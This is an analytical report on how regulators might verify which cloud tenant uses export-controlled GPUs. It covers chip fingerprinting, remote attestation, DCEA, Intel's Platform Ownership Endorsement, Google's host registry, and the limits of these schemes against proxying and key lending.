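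Picking the right chip out of 24 is much easier than out of 136,000, and Tee and Happel expect larger numbers of chips to require more runs. They have not established whether a fingerprint survives transport, a restart or a change of temperature, or whether an adversary could imitate a chip with software. The timing also isn't yet precise enough for the method's original purpose, locating chips. If the run time varied by only 10 milliseconds, the uncertainty about a chip's location would be 1,000 kilometers.

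Linking chips to accounts requires less precision. During a site visit, an auditor could record the fingerprints of 30 servers and the serial numbers on their chips. Later, a tenant could run the same test in its own session and send the auditor the result. A match would link the tenant's account to a serial number without using the provider's inventory or allocation records. The survey *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (Jin, Gohil and colleagues, 2020) mentions a related use, in which a chip's fingerprint proves which device carried out a computation.

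The link is reliable only if the tenant is honest. X could forward the auditor's request to a GPU it is allowed to have and use 800 others for its real work. A fingerprint also covers only the few seconds of the test, so an auditor who wants to know about all of March has to repeat the test at unpredictable times.

### Why better separation leaves less to measure

All of these experiments depend on leaks between tenants, such as delays in the cache, traffic on a shared connection or traces in memory. Attackers can use the same leaks. An auditor can use a fingerprint to tell that two accounts had the same board, but a spy can also use it to tell when to look for what the previous tenant left behind. Researchers therefore tend to publish their methods with advice on how to block them. Ristenpart and colleagues recommended letting customers pay for machines that nobody else uses. Tian and colleagues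 suggested erasing the memory and shuffling the order of the boards, and Amazon was informed of the follow-up work before it was published.

A provider that follows this advice protects its customers but makes outside tests less informative. HomeAlone detects no other tenant on an unshared server, but it may also detect none on a shared server whose provider has divided the cache between tenants, because the division that protects a tenant's data also hides the other tenant. A regulator who treats a negative result as proof of exclusive use would make the worst mistakes with the most carefully built clouds. Regulators also cannot reasonably ask providers to leave security holes open for auditors.

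Providers could instead disclose to tenants or auditors what these tests are used to infer. Zhang and colleagues note that a tenant with access to the hypervisor could list the virtual machines on its server, which would be more reliable than measuring the cache. In 2011 they saw no reason to expect public clouds to offer this access. An export license could require it, but the list would still come from software that the provider runs and can alter.

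## Cryptographic proof of whose machine a workload runs on

Remote attestation makes a provider's evidence harder to falsify because the chip signs a statement with a key that the provider does not have. Cloud companies offer it mainly with confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the provider's software cannot read it. A bank renting one, for example, wants proof that the encryption is on before it uploads customer data. The verifier, which checks the proof, can be an existing service or a program that the customer wrote, according to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*.

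### How a chip proves what it is

A chip signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. For an Nvidia GPU, the process has five steps:

1. Key: Nvidia fixes a secret key in each GPU and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. Measurement: When the GPU starts, it calculates a hash of its firmware. It combines the hash with its secret to derive another key, the attestation key, so a GPU with altered firmware ends up with a different one.
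3. Challenge: The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
4. Reply: The GPU puts the nonce and the measurements in a report and signs it with the attestation key. Nobody can reuse an old report, because it would contain the wrong nonce.
5. Check: The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate, makes sure that Nvidia has not revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with the expected values.

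*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes the keys and the five certificates in the chain, two from the GPU and three from its driver. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the nonce and the verifier's checks.

Processors work in a similar way. With Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), the processor measures a virtual machine's firmware when it creates the machine, and the operating system as it loads. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists another register that the tenant can use to record its own software. An Intel-signed program on the server then signs the measurements, along with 64 bytes that the virtual machine supplies, which normally include the nonce. The result is called a quote.

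A tenant who trains models needs evidence from both the processor and the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes Intel servers on which the verifier checks the processor's attestation quote and the GPU's attestation report together. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after that check succeeds. The hardware also encrypts the links between processor and GPU and among the GPUs.

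H200s can attest, even though Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence cannot run its daily authenticity check on them. *EnclaveX* explains that Hopper GPUs sign reports when they run in confidential mode. These reports could therefore prove that Company X's 400 GPUs are genuine Hopper chips, as long as the provider and X both use that mode.

An attestation check can fail for reasons other than fraud. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that GPU attestation may fail because of a known measurement mismatch, and tells customers to stop the virtual machine completely and start it again.

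### What an ordinary attestation leaves out

A server can send the same valid attestation reply from a data center in Johor or a basement in Shenzhen. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's attestation does not cover a machine's physical location. Intel's evidence includes a number that identifies the physical platform but does not name the company that operates it, according to three Intel engineers (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). Someone with physical access to a machine can undermine the guarantees of attestation, so a tenant has good reason to want to know who has that access.

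Separate proof of the provider's identity is not enough, because it can come from a different machine than the processor's quote. Suppose a small hosting company promises its customers that their data is on servers it rents from Google. As proof, it offers a quote from the processor and a signed statement from a security chip that Google has certified. In fact, the company runs the customers' virtual machines on a server in its own office and rents one Google server. When a challenge arrives, the processor in the office signs one statement and the security chip at Google signs the other. Both signatures are genuine, and both statements contain the right nonce.

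*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "mix-and-match" proxy attack. The paper proposes a scheme to tie the quote to a known provider's hardware, and Intel and Google each have a scheme with the same aim.

### Data Center Execution Assurance

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) comes mostly from researchers at Flashbots, which runs cryptocurrency trading software in confidential virtual machines. Its users often compete with one another under pseudonyms and have no contract with the cloud provider, so they want proof they can check themselves.

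DCEA relies on the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records hashes of the software the server loads as it starts. Each TPM has a permanent key. The provider signs a certificate for this key, and thereby vouches that the TPM is in one of its data centers. The stronger version of DCEA is for a customer who rents a whole server and runs confidential virtual machines on it:

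1. As the server starts, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and other host software into two of the TPM's registers.
2. A virtual TPM, a program on the host that imitates the chip for virtual machines, creates a signing key. The key works only while the two registers contain the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of this key.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the same key in its Intel quote.
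4. The verifier requests a quote and a TPM statement with fresh nonces. It checks that the key in one matches the key in the other, that their software measurements agree, and that the certificates lead back to Intel and to the provider.

If the hosting company in the example forwards a statement from its server at Google, the key that signed it should not match the key in the office machine's quote. Comparing software measurements would not be enough, because two servers with the same firmware and hypervisor produce identical values. Rezabek and colleagues stress that the provider's certificate for the TPM is what identifies the machine.

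They also prove mathematically that an attacker who controls all the host software cannot break the link between quote and TPM. The proof assumes that the chips are genuine and that the provider issues certificates honestly. The scheme also seems to depend on the approved host software refusing to sign for a virtual machine on another server, so someone has to review that software. Rezabek and colleagues want the hypervisor and the server's firmware to be open source so that third parties can review them.

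In the weaker version, the customer rents an ordinary confidential virtual machine and has to trust the provider to run the host and the virtual TPM properly. Rezabek and colleagues consider this reasonable because a provider that cheated would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain. That argument is good for a large cloud company serving a bank, but weaker for a small provider that earns $13 million a year from a tenant it does not want to name.

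Rezabek and colleagues timed each part of the process 500 times. These are approximate averages:

| Operation | Time |
|---|---|
| Statement from a virtual TPM | 0.3 seconds |
| Statement from a physical TPM | 0.55 seconds |
| Intel quote on Google's cloud | 0.05 seconds |
| Intel quote on a local server | 1.1 seconds |
| Comparison of the software measurements | 0.2 seconds |

These times add up to about 0.6 seconds for a virtual machine on Google's cloud and about 1.85 seconds for a whole server with a physical TPM. At the slower speed, hourly checks would take 22 minutes a month per server. The figures do not include GPU reports, which DCEA does not cover.

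Deployment is a bigger obstacle than speed. DCEA exists as a prototype on Google's cloud. Of the five providers Rezabek and colleagues compared, only Google offered everything both versions of DCEA need. Amazon did not offer Intel TDX. AMD's equivalent of TDX lacks the registers that record software after launch, and Arm's design has them but was not yet available in commercial chips.

DCEA can also fail because of an ordinary mistake. If a provider copies a virtual machine that already contains a signing key, both machines have the same identity, so a verifier cannot tell them apart. Rezabek and colleagues suggest a public register of keys that anyone could check for duplicates.

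### Platform Ownership Endorsement

Intel's scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), does not use the TPM. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, which compares POE with DCEA, explains that POE uses two identifiers, a permanent number for each processor and a platform number that each server generates when it first starts. The operator can reset the platform number.

The provider records the permanent numbers of its processors as they arrive. Intel signs a manifest that links the platform number to the processors in that server. The provider then signs an endorsement that the server with this platform number belongs to a named owner. Every quote from the server contains the platform number, so a verifier only has to check that it matches the one in the endorsement.

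Under the July 2026 draft standard by Bronk and colleagues, which sets out the format, the platform owner (a cloud provider or a fleet manager) signs the endorsements, not Intel. The signer and the named owner can be different companies. Each verifier has to decide which signers to trust, because the draft does not specify an authority to approve them.

In the draft, "owner" means the company that controls the server in practice. If a leasing company owns the hardware, a provider runs it, and a reseller rents it out, the endorsement should therefore name the provider. The endorsement has no field for the tenant.

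Neither Bronk and colleagues nor Flashbots report measurements of POE's overhead. It is probably small for a verifier, which only has to check one more signature and compare a 16- or 32-byte number. The provider has more work because it needs a separate endorsement for each server and an accurate inventory.

Intel has published free tools for creating and reading endorsements. The first release of the creation tool could only extract the identifiers, according to a moderator's notice on Intel's forum (Benny_Intel, *Platform Ownership Endorsements*). The July draft describes a version that can also sign. Flashbots knew of no deployment date.

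POE's main weakness is that an endorsement can remain valid after it stops being true. Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default, and the draft has no built-in way to revoke an individual endorsement. Bronk and colleagues advise providers to choose shorter periods and to reset a server to its factory state when it changes hands. The reset gives the server a new platform number, so the old endorsement no longer matches it.

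A dishonest provider can skip the reset. *Mind the Gap*, a short paper by Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach with the same title as the Flashbots article, warns that a provider could remove an endorsed machine from its data center and the machine would still produce valid proofs. For example, the provider in Malaysia could endorse a server in December 2026 and send it to Shenzhen a month later. A verifier who relied on POE alone might accept the server as the provider's until December 2031. A signal-delay check would be more likely to raise suspicion.

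POE also does not cover the hypervisor, so a provider could run altered host software on an endorsed server. Flashbots, which developed the competing scheme, still thinks proof of the hardware's owner is enough for the vast majority of users.

### Google's registry of hosts

Google already offers a simpler check to its customers. Intel's certificate for a TDX server contains an identifier of the physical platform. Google publishes a small file for each of its TDX hosts in a public registry, under that identifier. A verifier looks up the identifier in the registry, and if the file exists, the host is Google's.

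The example file in Google's developer guide *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* contains a location, "us-central1", and the date in February 2026 when Google last issued the host's attestation certificates. The file is therefore evidence of where Google recorded the host as being at that time, not of where it is today. The location is also imprecise, since us-central1 is a whole region.

The check takes very little work. Flashbots has added it to its verification software and describes it as a single web request per host. Flashbots would prefer Intel's scheme, which any provider could adopt, but notes that Google's is available now.

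The verifier has to trust Intel for the quote and Google for the registry. If Google moved a host and left the file online, the lookup would still succeed. An outsider also can't use lookups to discover hosts, because each lookup requires the host's identifier.

The guide also describes a feature that is more useful for export controls. Google customers group their machines into projects. When a virtual machine starts, Google hashes its project number, zone and instance number together, and the processor includes the hash in the quote. A verifier who knows the three values can recalculate the hash and confirm that this virtual machine started on this host under this project number.

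That comes close to an allocation record signed by hardware, and Google could not rewrite it later without invalidating Intel's signature. But Google's software supplies the project number, so the signature proves only that the number hasn't changed since it was signed, not that it was correct. Only Google's customer files link the number to a company.

### What a regulator would have to add

DCEA, POE and Google's registry help a tenant find out whose machine it is running on. A regulator instead starts with a known machine and needs to identify the tenant. The additions described below are inferences from how the three schemes work, and none of the schemes includes them.

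The regulator would need each customer's key to be tied to a verified legal identity. Company X would create a key pair, and an identity checker would carry out the usual customer checks, then sign a certificate linking X's public key to its company number and parent company. The checker should not be the cloud provider, because a provider that issues the certificates can invent a customer as easily as it can enter a false name in its files.

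X's virtual machines would then put the key into their quotes. A virtual machine supplies 64 bytes of each quote, enough for a 32-byte nonce from the regulator and a 32-byte hash of X's public key. X would also sign the nonce with its private key, since anyone can copy the public key. The regulator would then have evidence that a virtual machine on a particular host had X's public key in it a moment ago, and that whoever controls the private key agreed to this.

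If Google's project number is in the same quote, the provider and the customer have each made a claim about who the tenant is, so a false name requires both to lie. This helps against a customer that deceives its provider, but not when the two work together.

A processor's quote does not show how many GPUs the virtual machine has, so the regulator also needs a report from every GPU. For X's 50 servers, that means at least 50 quotes and 400 GPU reports. The regulator would count the distinct device certificates in the reports, because one GPU could otherwise produce several of them. If all 400 certificates are distinct and the chips are H200s, X has at least 6.33 million aggregate TPP.

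Each GPU report must also come from a GPU attached to the virtual machine being checked. The report contains the nonce and the firmware measurements, but apparently nothing about who is using the GPU. X's virtual machine could forward the challenge to a GPU in another building and return that GPU's report, much as the hosting company did with the security chip. To prevent this, the regulator could require each virtual machine to run a small program that collects reports only from the GPUs attached to that machine. The quote would have to show that X had started this program unaltered, and X would have to accept the regulator's software on its machines.

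The regulator should challenge all the machines at once, because a provider can move a GPU between virtual machines within minutes. The regulator would also have to repeat the challenge at unpredictable times, as with chip fingerprints.

Attestation could also help with the rule's exception for recommender systems. If a regulator had reviewed a company's recommender software, a quote could show that the company's virtual machine had started exactly that version. This would work only if the software did nothing else, because a general training program has the same hash whether the tenant uses it for video rankings or for a chatbot.

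### Why a signed statement cannot prove absence

Suppose all of this works, and 400 GPUs reply with X's key. The regulator then knows that X has at least 400 GPUs, but not whether it has 800, because a GPU that nobody challenged has signed nothing. No change to the cryptography would fix this, because signatures are evidence of the GPUs that produced them and cannot show that X has no others.

The regulator can set an upper limit only by accounting for all the other GPUs. This requires a complete inventory, which again has to come from the suppliers' sales records. Every GPU in the inventory must then reply with some customer's key, or the provider must show that the GPU is idle.

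Suppose a hall has 1,000 H200s. On one challenge, 400 reply with X's key, 560 with other customers' keys, and 40 do not reply. If the keys correctly identify the customers, X has between 400 and 440 GPUs, or at most 6.97 million aggregate TPP. X could exceed the 12 million threshold only if at least 358 GPUs failed to reply, so the regulator can tolerate a fair number of broken machines.

The method does not work if many customers decline to take part. A tenant that rents whole servers and does not use confidential mode produces no reports, so all of its GPUs count as silent. If a local university rents 360 of the 1,000 GPUs this way, the regulator can no longer rule out a breach by X. Every tenant in the hall would have to use confidential mode and hold a customer key, including the many to whom the export rule does not apply.

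Those tenants may object to telling a foreign government what they rent. For a related problem, Rezabek and colleagues suggest a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Their version lets a tenant prove that its machine belongs to one of several approved providers without revealing which one. A similar proof might let the provider show that the customers renting 560 GPUs have valid certificates and no covered parent, without naming them.

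An inventory of one data center and any others linked to it may be enough for the November 2026 rule. Finding out how much X rents in total would require an inventory of every provider in the world. Nvidia's records could supply much of that inventory, but replies from providers that refuse to cooperate would still be missing.

### Why a customer can lend its key

A customer key proves only that somebody had the key, not who uses the GPUs. Suppose a trading firm in Singapore passes its identity check and gets a certificate. It can send a copy of its private key to X, which already runs 400 GPUs under its own name and then starts another 400 under the firm's name. All 800 GPUs reply correctly, so the regulator counts 400 for each company even though X uses them all.

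A rule could require the firm to keep its key in a security chip that never releases it. That prevents copying, but the firm can still use the chip to sign whenever X needs a signature. X doesn't need the key if the firm rents the GPUs itself and gives X a login. The firm is then the tenant, so every signed statement is true.

The regulator could go further and require software that blocks remote logins from anyone else. X would then email its code and data to the firm, whose staff would run the job and send back the weights. At the hardware level, this looks the same as a firm training a model for itself.

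Keys would still make lending riskier. With ordinary records, a trading firm that is caught can blame a mistake by the provider or deny knowing about the account. Either excuse is much less believable if the firm's key signed a fresh challenge every day for six months. An investigator who finds a payment from X to the firm can compare it with a list of the GPUs that the firm claimed as its own, with dates and serial numbers.
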